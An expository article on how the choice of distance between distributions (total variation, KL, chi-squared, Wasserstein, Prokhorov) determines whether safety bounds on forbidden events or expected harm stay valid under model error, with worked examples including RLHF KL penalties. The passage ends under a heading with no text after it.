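# How the choice of distance between distributions decides whether a safety guarantee is continuous

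## What it means for a safety guarantee to be continuous

A safety guarantee for a learned system is usually a theorem that bounds some danger under a probability distribution, such as the probability of a forbidden event (at most one in a million, say) or the expected harm. The distribution belongs to an ideal learner or an exact model, and the system in use only comes close to it. Whether the guarantee carries over to that system depends on what "close" means. Probability theory has many ways to measure the distance between distributions, and the same two distributions can be very close under one and very far apart under another.

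Suppose a vehicle must not cross a line. In its designers' model, the vehicle always stops exactly at the line, but the real vehicle always stops one millimetre past it. The model is nearly right if we measure its error by the stopping position, but as wrong as possible if we measure it by the probability of crossing, which is 0 in the model and 1 on the road. Both measures are valid, so a designer who wants to rely on the model has to know which one the guarantee depends on.

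Let P be the reference distribution, which is the true or trusted one, and let Q be the learned distribution, which the implemented model represents. Every guarantee is an upper bound on the value of a function G that maps a distribution to a measure of danger, such as the probability of crossing the line or the average repair bill. Sometimes the proof is about P but the system acts according to Q, as when a theorem about an ideal learner must also hold for the network that engineers trained in its place. In the vehicle example, the designers did their calculation on Q, but real events follow P.

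Given a distance d between distributions, the guarantee is continuous at the distribution in the proof if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is an error level δ > 0 such that every distribution within δ of that one under d has a danger within ε of the danger in the proof. This is the usual definition of continuity with distributions in place of numbers, and whether the guarantee meets it depends on the choice of d. The idea is older than machine learning. Gibbs and Su (2002) recall in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* that, in robust statistics, a statistic is robust to small deviations in the data when it is a continuous function of the data's distribution under weak convergence (a notion of closeness defined in the next pages).

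Continuity guarantees that a small enough error keeps the change in danger within any chosen tolerance, but it doesn't specify how small the error must be. A modulus of continuity bounds the change in terms of the size of the error. It is a function ω that shrinks to zero with its argument and satisfies |G(P) − G(Q)| ≤ ω(d(P, Q)). In the simplest case ω(t) = Lt, so the danger can change by at most L per unit of error.

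Safety needs only half of this. Nobody minds if the operating system turns out less dangerous than the proof allows, so it is enough that

G(distribution in operation) ≤ G(distribution in the proof) + ω(d).

The danger may jump down but not up as the distribution moves away from the one in the proof. Mathematicians call this property of G upper semicontinuity. It means that, along any sequence of distributions that converges to the one in the proof, the limit superior of the danger (its largest long-run value) is at most the danger in the proof.

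The portmanteau theorem describes when the probability of an event is continuous under weak convergence. If the forbidden event is a closed set, meaning that it contains its own boundary, its probability cannot jump up when the distribution moves slightly away from the limit, though it can jump down. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives an example in which the event "equal to zero" has probability 0 all along a sequence of random variables and probability 1 in the limit. The event "past the line" is not closed, because it leaves out the line itself, so the vehicle's probability of danger can jump from 0 to 1 over a millimetre. The designers could redefine the forbidden event as "at or past the line", which is closed. This would not make the vehicle safer, but the model's probability of danger would become 1, so the false proof of safety would fail before anyone relied on it. Fixing the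 underlying problem requires a safety margin, or noise that spreads out the stopping point.

The same holds for averages. *Mostly contracting random maps* (2024), a paper on random dynamics, states a lemma that if a harm function is upper semicontinuous, its expected value cannot jump up under weak convergence. In general, the harm must also have an upper bound, which it always does on a compact space (in ordinary geometry, a closed and bounded region). Without a bound, an increasingly large harm can keep the average high even as its probability shrinks to zero.

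### The distances

Total variation, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It ranges from 0 to 1. On a finite or countable set, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over the outcomes. It is also the smallest probability that X and Y differ, over all joint distributions in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. This description makes many proofs shorter. Some papers double the definition. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), for example, uses a scale from 0 to 2. Constants copied from one convention to the other are wrong unless they are converted.

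The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, under P, of ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is not symmetric, so KL(P‖Q) is called forward KL and KL(Q‖P) is called reverse KL. Training Q on data from P makes forward KL small. Forward KL is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Reverse KL can still be finite in that case, but it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P.

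The chi-squared divergence χ²(P‖Q) is the sum over x of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), which equals the average under Q of the squared deviation of P(x)/Q(x) from 1. It is defined to be infinite if any outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments varies between authors.

The largest likelihood ratio is the maximum of P(x)/Q(x) over the outcomes. The safety argument for the quantilizer, an agent design that samples from the better part of a trusted distribution over actions, relies on a cap on a ratio of this kind. TV is a poor predictor of the largest ratio. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions on ten outcomes with the uniform distribution. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others. The second puts 0.2 on each of five outcomes. Both are at a TV of 0.5 from uniform, but the largest ratio to uniform is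 6 for the first and 2 for the second, and their KL divergences from uniform are 1.075 and 0.693.

The distances discussed so far compare probabilities outcome by outcome. The Wasserstein distance W1 also accounts for how far apart the outcomes lie. It is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Equivalently, it is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance.

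A sequence of distributions converges weakly to P when the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under P. On any separable metric space, which includes the usual ones, this happens exactly when the Prokhorov distance to P goes to zero. The Prokhorov distance between P and Q is the smallest ε for which P(B) ≤ Q(B widened by ε) + ε for every event B. A small Prokhorov distance therefore allows most of the mass to shift slightly and a little of it to shift anywhere.

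The table gives these distances for two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, P is the real vehicle and Q is the model, and both are point masses, one millimetre apart. In the second, P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, with heads and tails placed one unit apart.

| Distance | Vehicle: 1 mm apart | Coins: 0.50 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.00020 |
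| Reverse KL(Q‖P) | infinite | 0.00020 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.00040 |
| Largest ratio P/Q (1 if equal) | infinite | 1.02 |
| W1 | 0.001 m | 0.01 |
| Weak convergence as the difference shrinks | yes | yes |

As the gap shrinks, all the entries for the coins shrink together, but the first five entries for the vehicle stay the same unless the gap is exactly zero.

These distances can disagree even when neither distribution is a point mass. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) give an example in *Wasserstein GAN*, a paper on training image generators. Spread probability evenly along a vertical line segment, then shift the segment sideways by a nonzero distance θ. W1 is |θ|, TV is 1, and KL is infinite in both directions. They were concerned with data such as images, which fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays, so that a model's surface and the true one hardly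 overlap. Gibbs and Su give a more ordinary example. The number of heads in n coin tosses, suitably rescaled, converges weakly to the normal distribution, but its TV from the normal distribution is 1 for every n because one is discrete and the other continuous.

Examples like these tend to lead people who train models to prefer W1, which is reasonable for training but gives a weaker safety guarantee. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) finds that TV can be too crude for distributions with point masses and recommends the transport distance. Arjovsky and his co-authors want a training loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, which W1 provides and TV and KL do not. But because W1 is easier to make small, a small W1 error proves less about safety. The vehicle, for example, is over the line with a W1 error of one millimetre.

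The choice of distance also matters when a method builds the error into the guarantee from the start. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) trains an agent against the worst case in a ball of distributions around an estimated model of its environment. The paper defines the ball using the Sinkhorn distance, a regularised version of W1, and surveys related work that includes balls in KL, TV and W1. For such a ball around the model of the vehicle, the worst-case probability of crossing depends on the distance. In forward KL it is 0, because a ball of any finite radius contains only the model itself. In TV with radius 0.01, it is 0.01. In W1 it is 1 for every positive radius, because an arbitrarily small shift is enough to make the vehicle cross. As the radius shrinks, the worst-case danger over a ball converges to the model's own danger exactly when the danger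 is one-sidedly continuous in the distance that defines the ball.

### Which distance controls which

Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by KL:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2·TV(P, Q)², so TV ≤ √(KL/2).

(On the scale from 0 to 2, the constant 2 becomes ½.) Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the inequality in two steps. First, they record only whether an event A happened, which reduces P and Q to two coins with heads-probabilities p = P(A) and q = Q(A). Discarding information can never raise the KL divergence. Second, they write the divergence between the coins as the integral of (p − t)/(t(1 − t)) from t = q to t = p. Since t(1 − t) never exceeds ¼, the divergence is at least the integral of 4(p − t), which is 2(p − q)². Choosing the event with the largest gap makes |p − q| equal to TV. The constant is the best possible, and the coins in the table nearly attain the bound, with a KL of 0.00020004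 against a lower bound of 0.0002.

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on TV in terms of either forward or reverse KL, because TV is symmetric in P and Q. No general inequality bounds KL in terms of TV. If P is a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and Q is a coin that never does, TV is 0.01 but forward KL is infinite.

Above KL sit the chi-squared divergence and the largest ratio:

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(P‖Q)) ≤ ln(max P/Q).

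The chain comes from the Rényi divergences, a family that van Erven and Harremoës show to be nondecreasing in a parameter called the order. KL has order 1, ln(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. A bound on the largest ratio therefore controls KL, chi-squared and TV, but it is harder to obtain than a bound on any of those three.

W1 and TV control each other only under conditions, and the joint draw of X and Y explains both conditions. Whenever X and Y differ, the distance between them is at most the diameter of the space (the largest distance between any two points) and at least the smallest gap between distinct points. Averaging over the best joint draw gives

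W1 ≤ diameter × TV, and TV ≤ W1 / smallest gap.

The first inequality gives no useful bound if the space has infinite diameter. The second gives none if points can lie arbitrarily close together, as they can for the vehicle.

Continuity under weak convergence is a stronger property of a guarantee than continuity under TV. The Prokhorov distance is never larger than TV on any metric space, so a small TV implies weak closeness. A guarantee that is continuous under weak convergence is therefore also continuous under TV and, by Pinsker's inequality, under KL. The reverse can fail, because the probability of crossing the line is continuous under TV, with steepness 1, by the definition of TV, but discontinuous under weak convergence and under W1.

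The vehicle's guarantee is continuous under TV, but its model has a TV error of 1, so the bound on the crossing probability is 0 + 1 = 1, which is true of any probability. For a guarantee to be useful, it has to be continuous in some distance, and the model's error has to be small in that same distance.

On a bounded space, a guarantee that is continuous under W1 is also continuous under TV, because a small TV forces a small W1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that on compact spaces, convergence in KL, in either direction, implies convergence in TV, which implies convergence in W1. On these spaces, convergence in W1 is the same as weak convergence. On an unbounded space, convergence in TV does not imply convergence in W1, so a guarantee can be continuous under W1 but not under TV. Gibbs and Su cite an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley that puts probability 1 − 1/n at 0 and 1/n at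 the point n. As n grows, the TV from a point mass at 0 is 1/n, which goes to 0, but W1 stays at 1 because a mass of 1/n has to travel a distance n.

KL, like TV, can be very small even when the expected harm changes substantially. Suppose a harm of size 1,000 has probability 0.001 under P and 0.002 under Q, and there is otherwise no harm. Forward KL is about 0.0003 and reverse KL about 0.0004, but the expected harm doubles from 1 to 2, and W1 is 1. If the harm is instead a million, with probabilities of one in a million under P and two in a million under Q, both divergences are about a thousand times smaller, but the expected harm still doubles. When harm grows steadily with distance and distances have no upper limit, expected harm is therefore continuous under W1 but discontinuous under TV and KL.

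For expected values there are two simple moduli, one for each distance. If the harm h lies between a lowest and a highest value, the expected harm changes by at most (highest − lowest) × TV, because the joint draws differ with probability TV and each difference is at most the full range. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected harm changes by at most L × W1. *Integral Probablity Metrics*, a set of lecture notes updated in July 2025, derives both from one principle: a distance that is the largest gap in averages over a class of functions bounds the gap for every function that belongs to the class after rescaling. (The notes print half the range in the TV bound, which is right for the scale from 0 to 2 and too small by a factor of two on the scale from 0 to 1.)

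If overshooting costs 500 euros per metre, then by the second modulus the W1 error of one millimetre adds at most 50 cents to the vehicle's expected cost, even though the same error invalidates the guarantee about crossing.

### Finite sets and steep bounds

On a finite set of outcomes, much of this disagreement disappears. The distances between distinct outcomes have a positive minimum and a finite maximum, so TV and W1 bound each other up to constants, and weak convergence is equivalent to convergence in either. Van Erven and Harremoës show that convergence in forward KL is also equivalent if P stays fixed while Q approaches it. For every outcome that P allows, Q's probability approaches P's, so the log-ratio goes to zero. Outcomes that P rules out contribute nothing to an average under P.

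Q can approach P in TV and forward KL without approaching it in reverse KL. Let P be a coin that never lands heads, and let Q be a coin that lands heads with probability 1/n. TV is 1/n and forward KL is −ln(1 − 1/n), which is about 0.01 for n = 100. Both go to zero as n grows, but reverse KL is infinite for every n. This cannot happen if P gives positive probability to every outcome.

With countably many outcomes treated as separate symbols, TV and weak convergence are still equivalent, as noted in *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results* (2017), and convergence in KL is strictly stronger. TV convergence no longer implies convergence in forward KL either. If P has infinitely many possible outcomes and Q keeps only the first n of them, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, then TV and reverse KL go to zero as n grows, but forward KL is infinite for every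 n.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length has a finite set of possible outputs, so a guarantee that is continuous in one of these distances is continuous in nearly all of them. But the guarantee can be too steep to be useful. The vehicle's position also has finitely many possible values once a sensor rounds it to the nearest millimetre. The smallest gap between positions is then 0.001 metres, so TV ≤ W1/0.001. This makes the guarantee continuous, with a steepness of 1,000 per metre. For an error of one millimetre, the inequality gives only TV ≤ 1, which is always true, and the error can still put the vehicle over the line.

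The same sequences can converge under two distances but at different rates. Gibbs and Su report Su's result on a random walk with n coordinates, each of which takes one of 2ⁿ values. The walk gets close to the uniform distribution in at most n ln n steps by TV, 2n ln n by KL, and n² ln 2 by chi-squared. For n = 100, these formulas give about 460, 920 and 6,900 steps.

The constants are much worse for language models. Polyanskiy and Wu give a partial converse of Pinsker's inequality for discrete distributions, KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2·TV²/Q_min), where Q_min is the smallest probability Q gives any outcome. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token outputs, so Q_min is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. At a TV of 0.01, the upper bound on KL is therefore more than 1,000.

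The inequality is loose, but KL divergence and the likelihood ratio can still be very large when TV is small. Let Q be uniform over all these outputs, and let P follow Q 99% of the time and produce one fixed string the other 1%. The TV between them is 0.01, the same as between the two coins in the table. Their KL divergence is 10.8, compared with 0.0002 for the coins, and the likelihood ratio at the fixed string is about 10⁴⁶⁸, compared with 1.02 for the coins.

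So for a language model, the steepness of the bound often matters more in practice than whether the guarantee is continuous. Even a steepness of 1 can be too steep. If the proof bounds the probability of a forbidden output at one in a million and the TV error is 0.01, the bound that carries over is 1.0001%, about ten thousand times the original.

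## Guarantees that a forbidden event is unlikely

Many safety guarantees have the form "the unsafe set A has probability at most δ", where A might contain every stopping position past a line or every temperature above a reactor's limit. Suppose the proof is about a model Q, so that Q(A) ≤ δ, but real events follow P. By the definition of TV,

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q) ≤ δ + TV(P, Q).

The guarantee is therefore continuous under TV with constant 1. Nobody can lower the constant without knowing more about A, because the gap equals TV for at least one event.

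For a particular event A, the gap may be much smaller. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, also consider setwise convergence, under which the probability of each event converges, though some may converge much more slowly than others. Setwise convergence would be enough for a single forbidden event, but no metric corresponds to it, so it gives no measure of error to use in a bound.

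### When the probability can jump

Under weak convergence and W1, the same probability can jump, as it did for the vehicle. To turn that example into a sequence, let the model Q put all its probability at 0, reality Pₙ put all of it at 1/n, and the unsafe event A be everything above 0. As n grows, Pₙ converges to Q weakly and in W1, but Q(A) is 0 and Pₙ(A) is 1 for every n. The probability of A is the average of its indicator function, which equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. As the lecture notes *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) point out, an indicator is bounded but not continuous, so the definition of weak convergence does not require its average to converge.

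The portmanteau theorem settles when such a jump can occur. Smith (2026), in *A Self-Contained Proof of the Portmanteau Theorem*, presents it as seven equivalent statements and traces the name to Patrick Billingsley, who in 1968 packed them into one theorem as if into a suitcase. Three of them concern events, and the first makes precise the earlier remark that the probability of a closed set cannot jump up. If Pₙ converges weakly to Q, then

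- for a closed set A, the largest long-run value of Pₙ(A) is at most Q(A);
- for an open set A (one that contains none of its boundary), the smallest long-run value of Pₙ(A) is at least Q(A);
- for any set A whose boundary has probability zero under Q, Pₙ(A) converges to Q(A).

The lecture notes prove the statement about closed sets by replacing the indicator of A with a ramp. Let g equal 1 on A and fall steadily to 0 at distance r from A. Because g is continuous, its average under Pₙ converges to its average under Q. Since g lies between the indicators of A and of A widened by r, the limit superior of Pₙ(A) is at most Q(A widened by r). Because A is closed, the widened set shrinks to A as r goes to 0, and its probability under Q falls to Q(A). Taking complements gives the statement about open sets. Smith then applies the two statements to the closure and interior of a general A, which have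 the same probability under Q when the boundary has probability zero, so Pₙ(A) converges to Q(A).

The squeeze also limits the jump. In the long run, Pₙ(A) can exceed Q(A) by at most the probability that Q gives to the boundary points A leaves out. In the example that probability is 1, because Q puts all its probability on the point 0, which is on the boundary of A but outside A. If the model's stopping position had a density, as a normal distribution does, a single point would have probability zero and there would be no jump.

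The theorem also applies to whole trajectories. If the event is that a path ever rises above a height c, its boundary consists of the paths whose highest point is exactly c. *The Statistical Compass* notes that the event's probability converges if the limiting process has probability zero of producing such a path. A limiting process that holds a drone exactly at its permitted ceiling c fails this condition.

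It also matters which of the two distributions is the limit. So far the model has stayed fixed while reality varied around it. Engineers often face the opposite case, in which reality P is fixed and successive models Q₁, Q₂ and so on approach it, each with its own proof that Qₙ(A) ≤ δ. If A is open, the theorem then gives P(A) ≤ δ. If A is closed, P(A) may exceed δ. Suppose "at or past the line" is unsafe, and the vehicle stops 1/n of a metre short of the line in the nth model but exactly at the line in reality. The unsafe event then has probability 0 under every model and probability 1 in reality. Including the line in the unsafe set exposed the false proof for the vehicle earlier, but it doesn't help when the models approach the line from the safe side. In both cases, it is enough that the boundary of A has probability zero under the limit distribution.

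### When total variation is too strict

A designer could use TV to avoid the jump, but the vehicle's TV error is 1 however small the gap is. The TV bound is therefore useless for every event, even "the vehicle stopped more than a kilometre past the line". Kara and Yüksel make the same point about deterministic control systems, where any nonzero error in the predicted next state puts TV at its maximum, even as the model converges weakly to the true system.

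More data does not reduce the total variation (TV) distance if a designer uses the recorded stops themselves as the model. Even with a million stops, that model is discrete, so its TV distance from the smooth distribution that produced them is still 1.

The designer can either hold the model to a stricter requirement, so that a small W1 error is enough, or change the system so that a small W1 error becomes a small TV error.

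### Keeping a margin

Write Aʳ for the set A widened by r, meaning every point within distance r of A. Then for every r > 0,

P(A) ≤ Q(Aʳ) + W1(P, Q)/r.

To prove this, draw X from P and Y from Q jointly, so that the average distance between them is W1. If X lands in A, then either Y is within r of X, which puts Y in Aʳ, or the two are more than r apart. Therefore P(A) is at most Q(Aʳ) plus the probability that X and Y are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at most W1/r, because the average distance is at least r times the probability that the distance exceeds r. Gibbs and Su use the same steps with r = √W1 to show that the square of the Prokhorov distance is at most W1.

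If the W1 error is 0.01 m and the model always stops short of the line by a margin of more than 0.5 m, the real vehicle crosses the line with probability at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 on a single stop. The risk accumulates over repeated stops. The true crossing probability can be arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, if the vehicle matches the model 98% of the time and rolls 0.5 m too far the other 2%, W1 is exactly 0.01 m.

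The margin takes up half a metre of road, and the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the margin. To bring the bound down to one in a million with the same W1 error, the vehicle would have to stop 10 km short.

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) works out how much of this is unavoidable. For a closed unsafe set, the largest possible P(A) over all distributions within W1 distance w of Q is the smallest value, over all r, of

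w/r + the average under Q of max(0, 1 − (distance to A)/r).

This formula averages the ramp from the proof of the portmanteau theorem. The ramp never exceeds the indicator of Aʳ, and replacing it with that indicator gives the margin bound.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the worst case when the model is a list of N recorded outcomes. An adversary can move the outcomes by a total distance of N × W1, and moves those nearest to the unsafe set first. With 100 recorded stops and a W1 error of 0.01 m, the total is one metre. If every stop is half a metre short of the line, the adversary can push two of them to the line, and the worst case is 0.02. If ten are 0.1 m short and the rest 0.6 m, the adversary can push those ten, and the worst case is 0.10. The margin bound with r = 0.5 m gives 0.12 in this second example, slightly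 above the worst case.

Because W1 is an average, it doesn't distinguish a vehicle that is always off by a centimetre from one that is exact except once in a million stops, when it is off by 10 km. Both have a W1 error of 0.01 m. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, keep the two apart. They fix a tolerance ε and take the smallest probability ρ, over all joint draws, that X and Y are more than ε apart. The argument above then gives

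P(A) ≤ Q(A widened by ε) + ρ,

with no need for Markov's inequality. For the vehicle that is always off by a centimetre, ε is 0.01 m and ρ is 0, so a margin of just over a centimetre removes the risk entirely. For the other vehicle ρ is one in a million, and any margin at all will do. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that an error of this kind always splits into two steps: a move of at most ε for all of the mass, followed by a TV change of at most ρ. The margin deals with the move, and the guarantee's continuity under TV deals with the rest.

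The correction was developed for conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to draw a region meant to contain the true outcome with a set probability. The forbidden event is that the outcome falls outside the region. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, the planner raises the percentile of past errors by ρ and then adds a fixed allowance for the small moves. For 95% coverage with ρ = 0.02, it would use the 97th percentile plus the allowance. The original guarantee averages over the calibration data that the designers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds with high probability for the data they did collect.

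### Adding noise

The other repair adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the outcome, in the model and in the real system alike. After that,

TV(P with noise, Q with noise) ≤ W1(P, Q)/(σ√(2π)).

If P and Q are point masses a distance x apart, the noise turns them into two bell curves that cross halfway between their centres. The TV between these curves is the probability that the noise is at most x/2 in size, which is the area under a bell curve over an interval of width x. A bell curve is never higher than 1/(σ√(2π)), so the TV is at most x/(σ√(2π)). For general P and Q, we can draw X from P and Y from Q jointly so that the average distance between them is W1. The noisy distributions are mixtures of bell curves centred on X and on Y, and the TV between two mixtures is at most the average TV between the paired curves. Since the average distance is W1, the TV between the noisy distributions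 is at most W1/(σ√(2π)).

With W1 = 0.01 m and σ = 0.1 m, the TV error is at most 0.04, whereas it could be 1 without noise. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) proves a more general bound for one-dimensional noise with any symmetric density that never increases away from its centre. For Gaussian noise, the constant is the same in any number of dimensions, because only the component of the noise along the line between the two points matters. The paper also cites a similar bound for KL, which is at most W2²/(2σ²) after the noise is added, where W2 is the least root-mean-square distance that the mass must move. For a vehicle that is always off by exactly one centimetre, this noise reduces KL from infinity to at most 0.005.

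The noise must have a density. If it instead shifts the stopping point by a random whole number of centimetres and the model is off by a millimetre, the possible stopping points in the model and in reality never coincide, and TV stays at 1.

The noise must also act on the real system. Suppose the model's stopping position is normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the real distribution can be any at a W1 distance of 0.01 m from the model's. The crossing probability in the model is 0.50. By the worst-case formula, the real one can be about 0.78, because the stops that fall up to 8 cm short in the model could fall on the line in reality. If the noise also acts on the real vehicle, after the model's error has had its effect, the real crossing probability exceeds the model's by at most 0.04.

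Physical systems often have this noise already. Kara and Yüksel show that if a system's noise has a continuous density and enters its equations smoothly and invertibly, then models whose equations converge to the true ones also converge in total variation.

If designers have to add the noise themselves, the vehicle needs extra room. A vehicle that aims at the line with 10 cm of noise crosses it half the time, so the bound is 0.54. To reduce the crossing probability in the noisy model to one in a million, the vehicle has to aim about 0.48 m short of the line. That distance is nearly as large as the margin, but it gives a bound of 0.04 instead of 0.02. A margin is the better choice if designers can keep the system away from the unsafe set.

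Noise is more useful when the unsafe set is so scattered that widening it would cover most of the space. The inputs that an image classifier gets wrong can form such a set. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) alters each image at random before the classifier receives it. The paper proves that if the input distribution shifts by a W1 distance of at most ε, accuracy falls by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), the probability that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is at most ε/2 in size. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.04 again. The paper applies the result to small photographs under changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation.

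Kumar and colleagues' proof needs no assumption about the network. Earlier bounds relied on the network's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input), which is extremely large for deep networks. But the classifier has to work on images altered by noise, so they train it on images with the same kind of noise.

### Outcomes with no natural distance

The distance between stopping positions can be measured in metres, but a file is either deleted or not, and there is no obvious way to measure how close it is to being deleted. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this objection in general terms in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, where he defends his earlier claim that computing has "no meaningful metric" in which small changes have small effects. He takes the flip of one bit as the smallest change. Any two states of an n-bit memory are at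 most n flips apart, so if their values differ by D, at least one flip along the way changes the value by D/n or more. For example, going from the smallest 32-bit number to the largest requires at least one flip that changes the value by at least 134 million.

For the file, the objection is correct but harmless. Let "deleted" and "kept" be one unit apart. Then W1 equals TV, and widening the event "deleted" by less than one unit adds no outcomes to it, so the margin bound approaches the TV bound as r approaches 1. The margin doesn't help here because there is no discontinuity to remove. No other outcome lies arbitrarily close to "deleted", so the event has no boundary and its probability cannot jump. A slight error in the model also cannot make TV equal 1. A TV error of 0.01 means that the model's probability of deletion is wrong by one percentage point, which is the error that matters for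 safety.

The objection is stronger for longer outputs, such as the commands an AI system writes. The number of differing characters is a valid distance between commands, and the margin bound holds for it. But a command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by one character from a command that deletes everything. Widening the forbidden set by one character therefore adds many harmless commands that the system would also have to avoid, and few designers would accept that restriction.

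A discrete event sometimes depends on a continuous quantity. If a program deletes a file whenever a model's score exceeds 0.9, its designers can require the scores to stay below 0.8 for files that should be kept. Aolaritei and colleagues similarly use a scoring function to reduce complicated data to a score, then study only the shift in that score. This approach works only if the score is not too sensitive to the input. If the model's Lipschitz constant is very large, a tiny input error can move the score from below 0.8 to above 0.9.

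Designers can also build a distance into the system. Suppose the program deletes a file only after three approvals, and distance is the number of approvals that differ. Suppose also that the model predicts no approvals for a file that should be kept, and that W1 is 0.01, meaning the real system grants such a file 0.01 approvals on average. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of deletion by 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. This bound holds even if the approvals tend to go wrong together. If they failed independently, the probability would be far smaller. The drawback is that every legitimate deletion needs two extra approvals.

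## Guarantees about expected harm when harm has no upper limit

A bound on expected harm depends on how bad the outcomes can get as well as on how likely they are. Suppose a theorem bounds the expected harm under P, but the deployed system follows Q. If the harm h lies between 0 and a ceiling M, the expected harm under Q can exceed that bound by at most M × TV, by the modulus given earlier for bounded harms. With a ceiling of 10,000 euros and a TV of 0.001, the excess is at most 10 euros. Pinsker's inequality bounds M × TV by M√(KL/2). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives a bound of this kind for the rewards used to train language models, but considers it unrealistic because most reward models end in a layer that can output any number.

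When harm has no upper limit, the expected harm can even go to infinity while the error goes to zero. Suppose P puts all its probability on zero harm, and Q moves a probability of 1/n to a harm of n², instead of n as in Dudley's example. TV and forward KL still go to zero as n grows, but the expected harm under Q is n.

W1 also equals n here, so it does not go to zero. The earlier bound of L × W1 holds whenever harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, even if harm has no upper limit.

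The W1 guarantee doesn't cover harms that grow faster than distance, such as the energy of a crash, which grows with the square of the speed. Suppose all the probability is at speed 0, and one millionth of it moves to speed 10,000, in any units. W1, the average distance moved, is only 0.01, but the average squared speed rises from 0 to 100. For squared harms the right distance is W2, the root-mean-square version of W1, because the square root of the average squared speed changes by at most W2. In this example, both that change and W2 are 10.

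### Why KL needs thin tails

KL matters because developers often control it directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and subtract from that score a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the base model. If P is the base model and Q is the trained model, this divergence is the reverse KL, KL(Q‖P).

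The Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows what such a penalty can guarantee. Write E_P and E_Q for averages under P and Q. For every function f,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f].

To prove it when the last term is finite, multiply P's probabilities by e^f and rescale them to sum to one. The right side minus the left side is then exactly the KL divergence of Q from this reweighted distribution, which is never negative. Setting f = λ(h − E_P[h]) gives, for every λ > 0,

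E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^{λ(h − E_P[h])}]) / λ.

The average inside the logarithm is an exponential moment of the harm. If it is infinite for every positive λ, the inequality gives no bound. If harm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

Mroueh calls such results transportation inequalities. The square-root bound holds for every sub-Gaussian harm, that is, a harm whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution. Somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, add a term proportional to KL. For an exponentially distributed harm with mean 1, the bound is √(2KL) + KL, which still goes to zero as KL does.

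If designers calculate expected harm from a model Q and real events follow P, the two distributions swap roles in the bound. The bound then uses forward KL and requires harm to have thin tails under the model, which the designers can check.

### A heavy-tailed case

Suppose that under the base distribution P, harm exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t ≥ 1. Harm then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, but its exponential moments are all infinite, because for any λ > 0, e^{λt} eventually outgrows every power of t.

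The base gives a harm above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the average of the harms above that level is 1.5 million. Now let Q follow P with probability 0.999 and draw from this extreme tail with probability 0.001. The mean harm becomes

0.999 × 1.5 + 0.001 × 1,500,000 ≈ 1,501.5.

The divergence of the tail from the base is ln(10¹⁸), or about 41.4. Because KL is convex, KL(Q‖P) is at most 0.001 times that, which is less than 0.042 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The exact value is about 0.034. The mean harm rises by 1,500 here, whereas 0.034 nats could raise the mean of a normally distributed harm with the same variance by at most 0.22.

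The example works because KL depends on the logarithm of how rare an outcome is. Giving probability ε to outcomes that had probability p produces a KL of about ε × ln(ε/p) nats and adds ε times their average harm to the mean. If we make ε smaller and choose outcomes with proportionally greater harm, the KL approaches zero while the increase in the mean stays the same. For example, giving a probability of one in a million to harms above one billion raises the mean by 1,500, with a KL of only about 0.00005 nats. Therefore, no KL limit above zero can keep the mean below 1,500.

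### What chi-squared adds

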